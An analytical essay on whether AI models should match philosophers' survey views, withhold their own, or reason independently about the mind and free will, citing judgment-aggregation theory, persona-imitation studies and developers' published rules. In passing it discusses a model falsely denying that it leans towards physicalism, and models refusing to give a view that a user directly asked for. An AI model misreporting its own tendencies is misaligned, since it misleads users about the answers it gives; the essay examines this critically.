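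All four versions require the developer to choose a population to match, and that choice can reintroduce the developer's taste. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population should be for a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT, but don't answer. A developer could choose professional philosophers, philosophers of mind only, scholars of Buddhist and Hindu thought, or the public at large, and would get quite different figures for idealism or the soul. Publishing the choice lets critics object to it, which is better than a hidden preference but still isn't neutral. Reporting the shares handles the problem best, because the reply can include both the figure and the population it describes.

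### When majority views contradict each other

A model that gives the most popular answer among philosophers to each question can contradict itself, even if every philosopher is consistent. This can happen with just three philosophers and three claims about free will.

| | Earlier events settle every choice | If they do, nobody acts freely | Nobody acts freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free will denier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
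| Compatibilist | Yes | No | No |
| Libertarian | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each row is consistent except the last. Two of the three philosophers think earlier events settle every choice, and two think this would rule out freedom, yet two think people act freely. A model that followed the majority on each claim would accept both premises of a valid argument and reject its conclusion.

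This is the discursive dilemma, which List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, trace to legal scholars who noticed it in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. A majority of judges can accept each point while a majority finds the defendant not liable. In another example, three workers consider whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each of the three conditions for doing so wins a majority, but all three vote against the plan.

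List and Pettit proved that other voting rules do no better. Their theorem covers any set of claims that includes two independent claims and the claim that both are true. Suppose a procedure accepts every possible mix of consistent individual views, counts each person equally and applies the same rule to every claim. It can't always produce a collective view that takes a side on every claim, contains no contradiction and includes whatever follows from it. Philosophy has many sets of three or more claims that can't all be true together, although any smaller selection from the set can. List's *The theory of judgment aggregation* explains that simple majorities can conflict whenever the claims being voted on include such a set.

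The leading answers in the PhilPapers Survey on the mind, free will and zombies happen to be consistent with each other, partly because the free will question offers whole positions, such as compatibilism, and doesn't ask about their parts separately. Chatbot users do ask about the parts, and the same person may ask whether the laws of nature fix the future and later whether anyone is ever to blame.

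A matching model could resolve this in several ways, each with a drawback. It could follow the majority on the premises and derive the rest. In the example, its answer would then be that nobody acts freely, which only one of the three philosophers believes (and only 11.2% of those in the real survey). Choosing which views to treat as premises is also a philosophical decision. Someone who is surer that people act freely than of any theory about causes will start from the last column and reason backwards.

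The model could instead adopt a view only when it has more support than a simple majority. With three claims, a threshold of more than two thirds is enough to prevent contradictions. If more than two thirds accept each claim, fewer than a third reject any one of them, so the people who reject at least one can't make up the whole group. Somebody must accept all three, and since that person is consistent, the claims are too. But of the philosophers who chose a side, 61.8% accept physicalism and about 66% accept compatibilism, just short of the threshold. The model would have no view on either question. The threshold rises further for longer lists of connected claims, so the model would end up withholding views instead of matching those of philosophers.

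A third way to avoid inconsistency is to adopt one person's views as a package, which List and Pettit discuss as giving one member authority over the group's judgments. This would make a model that answers at random more consistent. A model that drew each answer separately would endorse both physicalism and the possibility of zombies in about one conversation in five, based on the shares among philosophers who picked one of the listed answers. It could instead draw one philosopher at the start of each conversation and answer everything as that philosopher would. It would then be as consistent as that philosopher, and its answers over many conversations would still follow the survey.

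The versions that use numbers avoid the dilemma. In the table, the three claims have support of 67%, 67% and 33%, and a person could hold those degrees of confidence without contradiction. The conflict appears only when someone rounds each share to "yes" or "no". Confidence set by vote share will be consistent as long as the same people answer every question, take a side on each, and are consistent themselves. In the PhilPapers Survey, different groups answered the additional questions, so small inconsistencies could arise. These conditions don't matter for a model that only reports the shares, because it isn't endorsing the claims.

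### How well models imitate philosophers

Drawing one philosopher per conversation requires either individual survey answers or a model that can imitate philosophers accurately. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) tested how well language models imitate philosophers. They collected the profiles and survey answers of 277 philosophers from PhilPeople, an online directory. They gave each model a philosopher's employer, doctorate, specialities and interests, told it that it was that philosopher, and asked it the 100 questions of the 2020 survey.

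Shi and Haupt tested seven models. Three were commercial (GPT-5.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since superseded), three were small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 4B), and the seventh was a version of the Llama model that they had trained further.

The imitated philosophers disagreed with each other less than the real ones did. Shi and Haupt scored every answer on a five-point scale from reject (0) to accept (1) and calculated the variance, a measure of spread, for each question. The average variance was 0.062 for the real philosophers and ranged from 0.026 (GPT-5.1) to 0.043 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) for the imitated ones. This means a real philosopher's answer was typically about one step on the scale from the average answer, while an answer from one of GPT-5.1's imitations was about two thirds of a step away. On ten of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave every philosopher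 the same answer.

The models' answers also depended too heavily on a philosopher's background. In GPT-5.1's answers, the correlation between specialising in the philosophy of biology and holding the biological view of personal identity was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. On that view, roughly, a person survives as long as the living organism does. In the full survey, the strongest correlation between any background and any position was 0.29. The word "biology" in the profile seems to have been enough to suggest the answer with "biological" in it. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, the correlation between specialising in the philosophy of religion and holding libertarianism about free will was 0.71.

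Some of the stereotypes are true, but others are exaggerated. In the real survey, 77.8% of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, about 61 points more than among other philosophers, and GPT-5.1 also strongly linked this specialism with theism. Specialists in ancient philosophy favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason by 26 points more than their colleagues do, but in the models' answers the difference averaged 69 points.

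Comparing 0.93 with 0.29 overstates the difference between the models and real philosophers, because the first figure comes from 277 imitated philosophers and the second from 1,785 real ones. Small samples produce more extreme correlations by chance, especially when researchers calculate about 9,000 of them. Among the 277 real philosophers, the strongest correlation was 0.57. The models' figure is still too high, but by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 3.2.

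A larger problem is that 81% of the human answers are missing. Each question has about 53 answers on average, and if the gaps were random, only about ten philosophers would have answered any given pair of questions. Shi and Haupt compare the correlations between answers to different questions and find that the models' correlations barely resemble the philosophers' (the best score is 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match). With so few people behind each human correlation, even a model that imitated philosophers very well would probably score badly.

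Missing answers may also inflate the human variance. Shi and Haupt suggest that philosophers skip questions they haven't thought about much. Those philosophers might otherwise have answered "agnostic", the middle of the scale, so leaving them out could make the profession look more divided than it is. The models are also missing 30 to 64% of their answers. Shi and Haupt attribute this to refusals and unreadable replies, but also report that every reply from the three commercial models was readable. A cleaner comparison would use only the questions that each real philosopher answered.

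The most serious reservation concerns temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness there is in a model's choice of words. Shi and Haupt set it to zero, so the model always gave its most likely answer. Suppose that 55% of the specialists in some field hold a view, and 45% of everyone else. At temperature zero, a model with perfectly accurate estimates of these figures would attribute the view to every specialist and to nobody else. This would produce both of the faults that Shi and Haupt found, by removing all disagreement within each group and turning a weak link between speciality and opinion into a perfect one.

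Some of the collapse is therefore built into the test. How much is unclear, because the researchers left repeating it at other temperatures to future work. The biology result is harder to explain away, since philosophers of biology in the full survey show no significant tendency toward the biological view. The study does show that a developer can't get the profession's spread of opinion by giving a model philosophers' CVs and taking its most likely answers.

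Shi and Haupt further trained the Llama model on 3,434 pairs of answers, each made up of a philosopher's real answer and its opposite, to prefer the real one. This brought the overall strength of the links between its answers closer to the human pattern, reducing the measured gap by 60%. But the model hardly improved at linking the right questions, and the variety of its answers fell by about 9% on the study's main measure. On 15 questions, including one about the identity theory of consciousness, all the imitated philosophers now gave the same answer. Shi and Haupt suggest that this kind of training may teach a model which answer is correct instead of how answers vary.

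Training on the shares themselves seems more promising. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, took about 1,500 questions from American opinion polls and trained a very small Llama model to give each answer a probability equal to the share of the public that chose it. On questions it had not seen in training, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. As an odd side effect, a model that Jo trained in a similar way on answers from a game show lost some of its creative ability. The PhilPapers Survey has only 100 questions, about a tenth as many as Jo used for training, so it isn't obvious that the method would carry over to philosophy.

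Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion from a similar experiment. They had GPT-3.5-turbo imitate 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had taken a survey about whether science describes reality. Respondents rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. The imitations' average rating differed from the real one by 8.4 points for the physicists and 8.9 for the philosophers. GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano did about as well at imitating the physicists.

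The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. An imitation can match a group's average without matching its spread. If half the group answers 0 and half answers 100, an imitation in which everyone answers 50 has the correct average. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera found a milder case. The humans' ratings had a standard deviation 12 to 15 points larger than the imitations'. Human ratings were often spread evenly across the scale or concentrated at one end, while the imitations' ratings clustered around a middle value. The imitations were also more consistent than the people, by 7.7 points for physicists and 5.0 for philosophers on a 50-point scale. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera suggest, in a remark they call provocative, that this might make machines the better philosophers. But if the goal is to match philosophers' views, the extra consistency is a defect because real philosophers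 are less consistent.

The test was also easier because each philosopher's prompt stated that person's own position in the debate, for instance structural realism, and so supplied part of the disagreement. The physicists are the better test, because their prompts gave only their field, experience and type of work. Shi and Haupt likewise withheld their philosophers' positions and had the models predict them.

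### Stating the shares without imitating anyone

A model can accurately describe how opinion in a group is divided and still be unable to answer in those proportions. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, showed this with a biased coin. They told a model how often the coin came up heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probability the model gave to "heads" was often far from the figure in the prompt. It did much better when they asked it to write out 30 flips in a row or to state the odds.

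They found the same with opinion surveys. The percentages GPT-4 stated for how a group would answer overlapped with the real figures by about 77% on average. Its own probabilities of choosing each answer overlapped by only 45%, less than the 64% from giving every option an equal share. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a test built on behavioural science data, found that most general-purpose models still describe a population better than they simulate it, though models specially trained to imitate people tended to do the reverse.

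The simplest fix for the random version of matching is to have an ordinary random number generator choose the view. It can pick "physicalism" 61.8% of the time, and the model can then write the reply. This removes the technical obstacle but doesn't make the answers right more often.

A model that states accurate percentages may not answer in line with them either. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three open models to predict how people in various countries answered the World Values Survey. On 37% of the questions, the answer a model predicted would be most common differed from the one it would have given when playing a member of that group. An auditor who checked only a model's statements about philosophers would therefore learn little about how it answers when a user asks for its view.

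Liu and colleagues also found that a model can score well on stated percentages with little information about the group. One model's figures matched opinion in Mongolia more closely than in almost any other country, although its training had included virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolian opinion was very evenly divided, so a fairly even guess came close. The same could happen with philosophers, so a high overlap on a divided question is weak evidence that a model has learned how opinion divides. Someone who knew nothing about the profession and gave a third each to physicalism, non-physicalism and "other" would overlap 81% with the survey, well above the 65% for the models' own answers.

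The PhilPapers questions require none of this guesswork, because the figures are published and a model can recall them or look them up. That is much easier than imitating 277 people or inferring what a population thinks. For questions the survey didn't ask, such as how philosophers divide between idealism and dualism, a model can only estimate. It could reasonably do so, as long as it adds that no one has surveyed philosophers on the question.

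## The case for stating no view

A reticent model explains the arguments about the mind without giving its own view. The first reason for reticence is the size of the audience. A physicalist who teaches philosophy might influence a few hundred students a year, and those students can easily find a dualist in the same department. A few language models talk with more than a billion people, and nearly all of the recent ones choose physicalism when forced to choose. If they volunteered that answer, people who consulted several models would be getting a single opinion that seemed like several.

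Anthropic gives a similar reason for caution in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing so. Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine a thousand different people sending the same message and choose its reply as a policy for all of them. The company has risky requests in mind, such as questions about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas, but the exercise also suits metaphysics. Suppose a thousand people ask whether the mind can outlive the body. Some are writing an essay, some have just lost a parent, some are devout, and some are fourteen. The model often can't tell them apart, so any opinion it gives to help the essay writers also goes to everyone else.

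Whether the mind is physical bears on whether anyone survives death, and whether people act freely bears on whether anyone deserves punishment. For many people, the answers are part of their religion or their sense of what life is for. An AI company has no special authority on these questions. It has none in medicine either, but there it can pass on what doctors agree about, while philosophers disagree about the mind.

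Reticence may also serve the user better. Someone who asks a chatbot for the boiling point of ethanol needs only the number, but someone who accepts physicalism on a chatbot's word gains very little, because they won't be able to answer a dualist's objections. This argument doesn't depend on the model being wrong, so it is stronger than the argument from scale. If physicalism is true and good reasons support the models' answer, it isn't obviously bad for a billion people to hear it, but they would still be better off understanding why it is true.

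### Having no view, keeping it quiet and refusing to give it

"Stating no view" covers several kinds of behaviour, and an argument for one doesn't always support the others.

A model might have no leaning to state, because it picks each side about equally often or always answers that the arguments seem evenly balanced. The polls suggest that few recent models are like this on questions about the mind.

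A model that leans towards physicalism might not volunteer the fact. It could help a student with Descartes without adding its own view. Doctors and schoolteachers treat their politics this way, and hardly anyone thinks them dishonest. Users lose little, because they can still ask for the model's opinion.

Refusing to give a view is harder to justify as a way of letting users think for themselves when a user has directly asked for one, because the user is denied something specific that they want. Scale doesn't fully justify refusing either. The worry about scale is mainly that people will absorb a view without noticing, and a person who asks for an opinion knows that they are getting one. Refusal makes most sense if people give a chatbot's opinion too much weight even when they know it is only an opinion.

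A model can also deny that it favours a side, typically by replying that an AI has no opinions. This may be literally true if opinions require beliefs and models have none. But most users will take it to mean that the model's answers don't favour a side, which is false if the model picks physicalism nine times out of ten. The model could honestly decline to give a view by saying that it tends to pick one side when pressed, but would rather help the user weigh the arguments.

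OpenAI draws a similar line for secret instructions. In an example from its *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, a model has instructions never to use the word "delve", and a user asks whether its instructions include that word. OpenAI wants the model to reply that it can't help. It counts "No" as a violation, because the model "should refuse rather than lie". Opinions aren't instructions, but a model that leans towards physicalism and tells users it has no leaning is also giving a false answer.

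### What developers' rules cover

Anthropic's main rule about holding back opinions is that Claude should by default give balanced information on "political and social topics" and avoid offering unsolicited political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. Anthropic lists religion among the divisive subjects that need particular delicacy, but it doesn't mention the mind or free will in the rule.

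Questions about metaphysics fall under Anthropic's general rules on honesty. Claude may share its opinions or keep them to itself, though it should be wary of promoting them. Anthropic also wants it to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. But Claude shouldn't give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, which Anthropic calls "epistemic cowardice". For example, Claude could tell a user that it would rather not say whether people have free will, and then set out the arguments. It shouldn't avoid the question by saying only that free will is a fascinating topic with many perspectives.

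Anthropic lets Claude answer within a framework when the context makes that framework clear. Claude can explain what a tarot card means without saying whether tarot works, since the user can always ask that separately. Similarly, it can explain what a Buddhist text teaches about the self without endorsing or rejecting the teaching. Many questions about philosophy are probably of this kind, and in answering them Claude seldom has to decide whether to withhold its own view.

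Companies that build products on Claude can change some of these defaults. A company that runs a debating app, for example, can turn off the default of giving balanced arguments, so that Claude argues only for dualism. Anthropic doesn't count this as lying, because everyone involved knows that Claude isn't stating its own view.

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. OpenAI later changed the wording, and thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", both of which users can override. OpenAI summarises the aim as being objective by default and not steering users with an agenda. This wording isn't limited to politics, so it seems to cover questions about the mind and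 free will too.

The word "objective" is hard to apply to metaphysics. A physicalist could hold that it is objective to say the mind is physical, just as it is objective to say the earth is round. Someone else could think being objective means describing the dispute without taking a side. A model trained only to be "objective" could learn either meaning.

Both companies treat their rules as aims. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour, and OpenAI calls it partly a target because models don't yet follow it perfectly. The web version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* includes a similar warning about Claude.

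A rule based only on the topic would serve some users badly. In one example in the *Model Spec*, a person who hasn't slept for two nights feels "closer to universal truths" and wants to fly to Iceland at once. A balanced survey of theories of reality would be a terrible reply. OpenAI wants the model to respond to the person's condition by encouraging rest and suggesting that they talk to a mental-health professional or someone they trust.

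### Questions about the model's own consciousness

In March 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered the question "Are you conscious?" with a plain no, adding that it had no inner life and no "self" behind the screen. *AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026) reports this answer and a similar one from xAI's Grok 4, which also told users to be deeply suspicious if its answer ever became yes. Comșa, who works at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, thinks it highly likely that such answers come from post-training rather than from any self-assessment.

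A model that flatly denies being conscious takes a side in the debate about the mind. Some philosophers and scientists think that consciousness depends on features of living organisms that no computer program has, which would mean that no language model is conscious. Functionalists think that a silicon machine organised in the right way could be conscious, so a functionalist who thinks that Gemini isn't conscious has to add that Gemini lacks the right organisation, and ideally say what is missing. Most models choose functionalism in the largest poll, and a model that does so while flatly denying that it is conscious should give its users that further explanation. A model that declines to discuss physicalism but flatly denies being conscious has already revealed part of the view it was withholding.

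Anthropic does not ask Claude to affirm or deny that it is conscious. The company is itself unsure whether Claude's interests matter morally, and accepts that if there is a hard problem of consciousness, some questions about AI sentience may never be fully answered. It wants Claude to be able to admit uncertainty about its own experience while staying clear about its values, and to explore the question without assuming that its case must resemble a human's. OpenAI seems to have moved in the same direction. In a forum post, *James Diacoumis's Shortform*, Diacoumis says that a revision of the *Model Spec* encouraged models to express uncertainty about their consciousness instead of categorically denying it. In The Decoder's *OpenAI leaves the question of AI consciousness consciously unanswered*, OpenAI's Joanne Jang neither claims nor denies that ChatGPT is conscious, and separates that question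 from how conscious it seems to its users.

Comșa argues that agnosticism is the only justified position on AI consciousness, because scientists have no accepted theory of consciousness even for humans. This is a good reason for a model not to flatly deny being conscious. But if it said only "nobody knows", it would omit Comșa's observation that most experts doubt that current systems are conscious and are less sure about future ones. A fuller reply would report that doubt and explain that the experts disagree about the theories behind it. It would also warn the user not to put much weight on the model's own testimony, since training shapes whatever answer it gives. Users are already divided on the question. In a survey Comșa cites, about 20% of American adults thought that sentient AI exists.

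### A definition of neutrality, tried on free will

Rules that ask for balance or objectivity don't explain how to tell when a model has achieved it. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a test that a developer could run. The developer takes an answer to a controversial question and asks people on each side whether it fairly includes their view, among others. They can approve the answer without agreeing with it or liking it best. Among answers that an equal percentage of each side approves, the most neutral is the one with the highest percentage. Stray calls this maximum equal approval. It resembles Wikipedia's policy, under which editors try to describe a dispute so that all the main participants accept the description.

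Stray meant the test for politics, but it is easy to apply to free will. Suppose a user asks whether people have free will, and a developer shows four possible answers to compatibilists, libertarians and people who deny free will. The percentages here are made up.

| Answer | Compatibilists who approve | Libertarians who approve | Deniers who approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Yes, because freedom only requires acting on one's own wishes | 90% | 20% | 20% |
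| B: It's a deep question that people have debated for centuries | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| C: The main argument for each view | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| D: The main argument for each view, and the best objection to it | 85% | 75% | 75% |

Answer A fails because it satisfies only compatibilists. Answer B treats everyone equally badly, and Answer C does better. When people complain about bland chatbots, they have replies like B in mind, and the test shows that neutrality doesn't require such replies.

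Every side prefers answer D to C, but C would win under a strict reading of the definition because D's three percentages aren't equal. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. D wins by that definition, because at least 75% of each side approves of it. A developer should probably use this second definition and judge each answer by its least satisfied side.

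The test would also catch slants that are easy to miss. An answer might begin by defining free will as the power to have done otherwise given exactly the same past. Most compatibilists reject that definition, so the answer is slanted against them even if the rest is balanced. Defining free will as the control over our actions that makes praise and blame fair would probably get more approval from all three groups.

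The result depends, however, on how the developer divides people into sides. Suppose the developer sorts philosophers into those who think people have free will and those who don't. In the 2020 survey, compatibilists make up about three quarters of the first group, and libertarians the rest. An answer that explained compatibilism and the denial of free will, but left out libertarianism, could win the approval of three quarters of each group. It would count as quite neutral even if every libertarian objected, but would fail if the developer treated libertarians as a separate group.

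Stray would give a position its own side if many people hold it, or perhaps if it matters to many people. The choice of sides therefore depends on whom the developer surveys. Three sides may be enough for philosophers, but among the public, believers in divine predestination would deserve one too, and a survey of philosophers might miss their view.

Part of Stray's justification is also specific to politics. Citizens with opposed values have to live under the same laws, and Stray argues that a fair answer respects the equal dignity of the people who hold each view, even if one view is much worse. Philosophers arguing about free will are mostly trying to find out what is true, and nobody has to live under the theory that wins. Fair representation still helps a user who wants to judge the theories, but for a different reason. The user needs the best version of each theory, and perhaps only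 the people who hold it can recognise that version.

Equal approval doesn't require that an answer have no influence on people's opinions, and Stray explains why a developer shouldn't aim for no influence. If a developer measured people's opinions before and after a conversation and trained the model to keep them the same, the training would penalise the model for giving good reasons to change one's mind as well as bad ones. The model would then learn to hide good arguments or even to lie. For example, if a user assumed that determinism rules out free will and had never heard of compatibilism, the model would avoid bringing it up, because explaining it might change the user's mind.

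Equal approval does not strictly require the model to withhold its view, either. An answer could set out all three positions on free will well and then add that the model finds compatibilism most convincing. Some libertarians would still agree that it fairly included their view. A developer could find out whether enough of them would by testing the answer with and without its last sentence.

### How far a model's slant moves people

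Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues had people talk about politics with several language models. The researchers asked the models to hold a conversation and include their "own subjective thoughts", without asking them to persuade anyone. People of every political orientation became more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. Stray notes that this shift is larger than Donald Trump's eventual margin in the popular vote.

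This supports the worry about scale, because nobody had asked the models to campaign. It supports reticence less strongly, because the models gave their opinions throughout. A model that kept its opinions to itself but presented the same facts with the same emphasis might have changed people's views just as much. Stray also cautions that a shift towards one side doesn't prove bias. If people changed their minds because they heard better arguments, they may have benefited from the conversation. The result is worrying if the models left out facts or arguments that supported the other side.

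Potter and colleagues measured voting intentions, and metaphysical beliefs may be easier or harder to change. Someone who grew up believing in the soul, in a community that shares the belief, may be much harder to persuade than a wavering voter. But someone who has never wondered whether determinism rules out free will might well adopt the first answer that sounds sensible.

People may seldom ask a model for a verdict. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. People more often asked for things that would help them decide, such as where a candidate stood on an issue. At that rate, a billion conversations would still include about 100,000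 requests for voting advice. But for each such request, there were several hundred other conversations about politics in which a slant could matter.

People may treat metaphysics in the same way, although asking a chatbot about the soul could feel less like giving up a civic duty than asking it how to vote. If they do, a rule against stating opinions would leave most of the model's influence in place. A summary of the debate about consciousness could favour physicalism by presenting only the weakest argument for dualism, even if every sentence were true. Anthropic counts selective emphasis as a way to create a false impression, so its honesty rules apply to such a summary even though the summary states no opinion.

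Defenders of reticence can reply that this is a reason to check summaries as well as opinions. A developer could ask a model for the best case for physicalism and the best case for dualism, and have philosophers on each side grade both. That would be worth doing under any policy, but it is expensive and can't cover every essay that a model helps to write. Telling users about the model's leaning is cheaper. A reader who knows that a textbook's author is a physicalist can read the chapter on dualism with that in mind, but users of a reticent model can't do the same because they haven't been told its leaning.

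Models can also narrow what people hear about by leaving things out. *Narrowing the Horizon* studies this by counting the topics models mention instead of the opinions they express. It asked 29 models for solutions to climate change, using 64 wordings and repeating each one 50 times, and sorted the replies into 48 topics. It concludes that specialised models can help preserve a broader range of perspectives. It also cites a comparison in which 27 models' answers contained a narrower set of claims than basic web searches, and several studies in which AI had a homogenising effect on its users.

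A reticent model could have the same fault in philosophy. If it always explains physicalism and dualism and never mentions idealism, its users may not learn that idealism exists, even though the model has expressed no opinion about it.

The narrowing could get worse over time, because future models will learn partly from text that current models write. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this on a small scale. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or sixteen small models. They then retrained each group for ten rounds on the text its models had jointly produced, and measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text. A single model did best at first but soon deteriorated. Groups of four did best on average over all ten rounds, and the best group size increased with the number of rounds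 counted. Adding 10% of the original text in each round helped, but less than using more models did.

The models in this experiment were tiny, and they differed in their training data, not their philosophical views. If the result carries over to views about the mind, declining to take a side would do little to counter narrowing. Ten models that all explain the same two theories with the same examples and then decline to take a side would be as uniform as ten that all endorse physicalism. Developers would do better to train models that differ in what they explain.

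### Whether silence misrepresents philosophy

Very few philosophers are undecided about free will. PhilPeople's *Free will* puts the undecided share at 4.1% in the 2009 survey and 5.1% eleven years later. A user who hears from every model only that the question is open could easily conclude that most philosophers have no answer.

A model can decline to state a view without recommending that nobody have one, just as a history teacher can keep her vote private without telling her students not to vote. But the model misleads readers if it implies that philosophers have no views either, for instance by ending its answer with "ultimately, nobody can know". That also states a view, because it is a philosophical claim about the limits of knowledge.

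A model can correct the false balance of giving every view the same space by stating what share of surveyed philosophers holds each one. Stray's test allows this, because it counts a small group's approval as much as a large one's but doesn't require equal space for their views. Someone who denies free will might accept a three-sentence account of their view as fair if it gave the argument correctly and reported that about one philosopher in nine agrees.

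Weak arguments are harder to handle than unpopular views. People sometimes argue that we have free will because quantum physics shows that some events happen by chance. A model that listed this argument next to the best libertarian ones without comment would imply that it was about as good. To warn the user, the model has to judge the argument, and a critic may ask why it should judge individual arguments but refuse to say which view they support overall. The model can reasonably judge an argument without judging the view it supports, because a bad argument for a view doesn't make the view false. It can point out that a chance event in the brain doesn't by itself give anyone control over a choice, and still leave open whether libertarians are right.

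## The case for models reasoning to their own conclusions

A model is already doing a little philosophy when it explains why quantum chance doesn't by itself give anyone control over a choice, because it has found the step where an argument fails. Under the third proposal, independent reasoning, the model would keep reasoning this way until it reached a verdict on the whole question.

The main reason for models to reason to their own conclusions is that philosophy proceeds by argument. Most philosophers are compatibilists, but *Six Roles for Inclination* points out that a paper defending compatibilism by citing its popularity would be unacceptable. Readers would want to know why so many people hold the view. A survey doesn't give those reasons, so a model that only repeats the figures can't check whether the majority is mistaken.

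A model that matches the views of professional philosophers cannot help correct a mistaken consensus among them. Many of the leading British philosophers of the 1880s were idealists. A model that matched their views would have favoured idealism until enough of them or their successors changed their minds, and it would have contributed nothing to the arguments that persuaded them.

Clay and Ontiveros argue that AI could affect philosophy as much as the advent of writing did, and that philosophers have some obligation to help develop it. But none of the 21 American philosophers interviewed for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* was convinced that the models of 2024 could reliably help with the hard part of their work. They said that a good human colleague listens charitably but is also willing to push ideas boldly, and the study attributes the models' failure partly to their lack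 of stable beliefs. Making models match philosophers' views or withhold their own would not fix that.

Attitudes may have shifted since. Dan Kaufman, who dislikes the trend, writes in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (Leiter Reports, 2026) that a number of academic philosophers now use AI in their research and that many of their colleagues sympathise.

### Deferring to other people

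Philosophers have debated deference mostly in ethics. Suppose a reliable friend tells a man that eating meat is wrong. He may then know it is wrong, but he can't explain why or work out whether eating eggs is wrong too. Alison Hills (*Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, 2009) thinks he lacks moral understanding. According to *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, which criticises her account, she treats such understanding as a matter of skill. Someone who has it can explain why an act is wrong, follow other people's explanations, and work out what else is right or wrong. Hills infers that people who want to understand should disregard moral testimony, even when it is reliable. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) replies that this doesn't follow, because falling short of the ideal doesn't make knowledge without understanding bad to have.

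Some of Hills's case applies only to ethics. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, she also holds that an action has no moral worth if the person merely deferred to someone else about what to do. Accepting a metaphysical view such as physicalism earns no moral credit, even when someone accepts it for the right reasons.

The point about understanding does apply to metaphysics. Someone who learns that 52% of philosophers favour physicalism has learned a fact about philosophers, but it doesn't help them work out whether a person would still feel pain after surgeons had replaced each neuron with a chip. The reply applies too, since they are still better off knowing the figure. Hills's argument is therefore a good reason for a model to add reasoning to the figures, but not to leave the figures out.

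The case against independent reasoning is that it can look arrogant. In *The Reflective Epistemic Renegade*, Frances considers philosophers who disagree with people they know to be better than them on the disputed topic. He thinks this happens less often than most people suppose and is sometimes innocent, but that the dissenter is to blame in a troublesome number of cases. A model that rejected David Lewis's view of the mind while recognising that Lewis was the better philosopher would be open to the same charge.

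But deferring to philosophers can lead a model to strange conclusions. In *Philosophical Renegades*, Frances lists some things that philosophy professors believe, including that there are no baseballs, that twice two isn't four and that fire engines aren't red. Deference also gives little guidance on questions about the mind, because the best philosophers disagree about them.

Barnett's *Philosophy Without Belief* offers a way to be both independent and humble. He describes Pat, a physicalist who finds the arguments for physicalism persuasive and the objections weak. Over the years most of her colleagues become dualists, but their new arguments don't impress her. If she respects her colleagues, she should now think that dualism is probably true. But it would be odd for her to stop being a physicalist just because physicalism had gone out of fashion. Barnett concludes that Pat should have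 both an *inclination* toward the view the arguments seem to her to support, setting aside how many people hold it, and an overall confidence that takes other people's views into account.

A model could tell a user both that the arguments seem to favour physicalism and that it puts the probability at only 55% because so many able philosophers disagree. A user who has to act on the answer needs the probability, while a philosopher looking for a flaw in an argument will get more from the model's view of the arguments. Barnett makes a similar distinction for doctors. If 45 of 50 doctors think that drug X works better than drug Y, and large majorities of them are usually right, a doctor who favours Y should still give her patients X, though she may do more good by researching Y.

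He also shows that dissent can make a group more accurate. Five people on a team vote on a yes-or-no logic problem. Vi is right 90% of the time and each of the others 75%, and their errors are independent. If everyone copies Vi, the team is right 90% of the time. If everyone votes for their own answer, the majority is right about 93% of the time. When Vi is right, the majority is right if at least two of the other four agree with her, which happens 95% of the time. When she is wrong, at least three of the others must be right, which happens 74% of the time. The total is 0.90 × 0.95 plus 0.10 × 0.74, or about 0.93.

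*Six Roles for Inclination* stresses that the gain disappears if the team members make the same errors. Suppose that Vi's four teammates learned logic from the same faulty textbook and always give the same answer. They outvote her whenever she disagrees, and the team's accuracy falls to 75%. Language models trained on much the same text may resemble those four teammates. If so, forty models that reason their way to physicalism add little more to the debate than one would.

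### The zombie argument, step by step

Chalmers's zombie argument is a good one to try on a model because it has only three premises and philosophers are divided over it.

1. Zombies are conceivable, meaning that the description of one contains no contradiction.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If zombies are possible, physicalism is false.

It follows that physicalism is false, so a physicalist has to reject at least one premise.

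The third is the least disputed, since it follows almost directly from the definition of physicalism, but it has one loophole. Physics describes what an electron does, such as repelling other electrons, but arguably not what it is in itself. If the inner nature of matter helps to produce experience, a world could match ours in everything physics describes and still contain no experience. A philosopher who counted that inner nature as physical could accept that such zombies are possible and remain a physicalist, at least in name.

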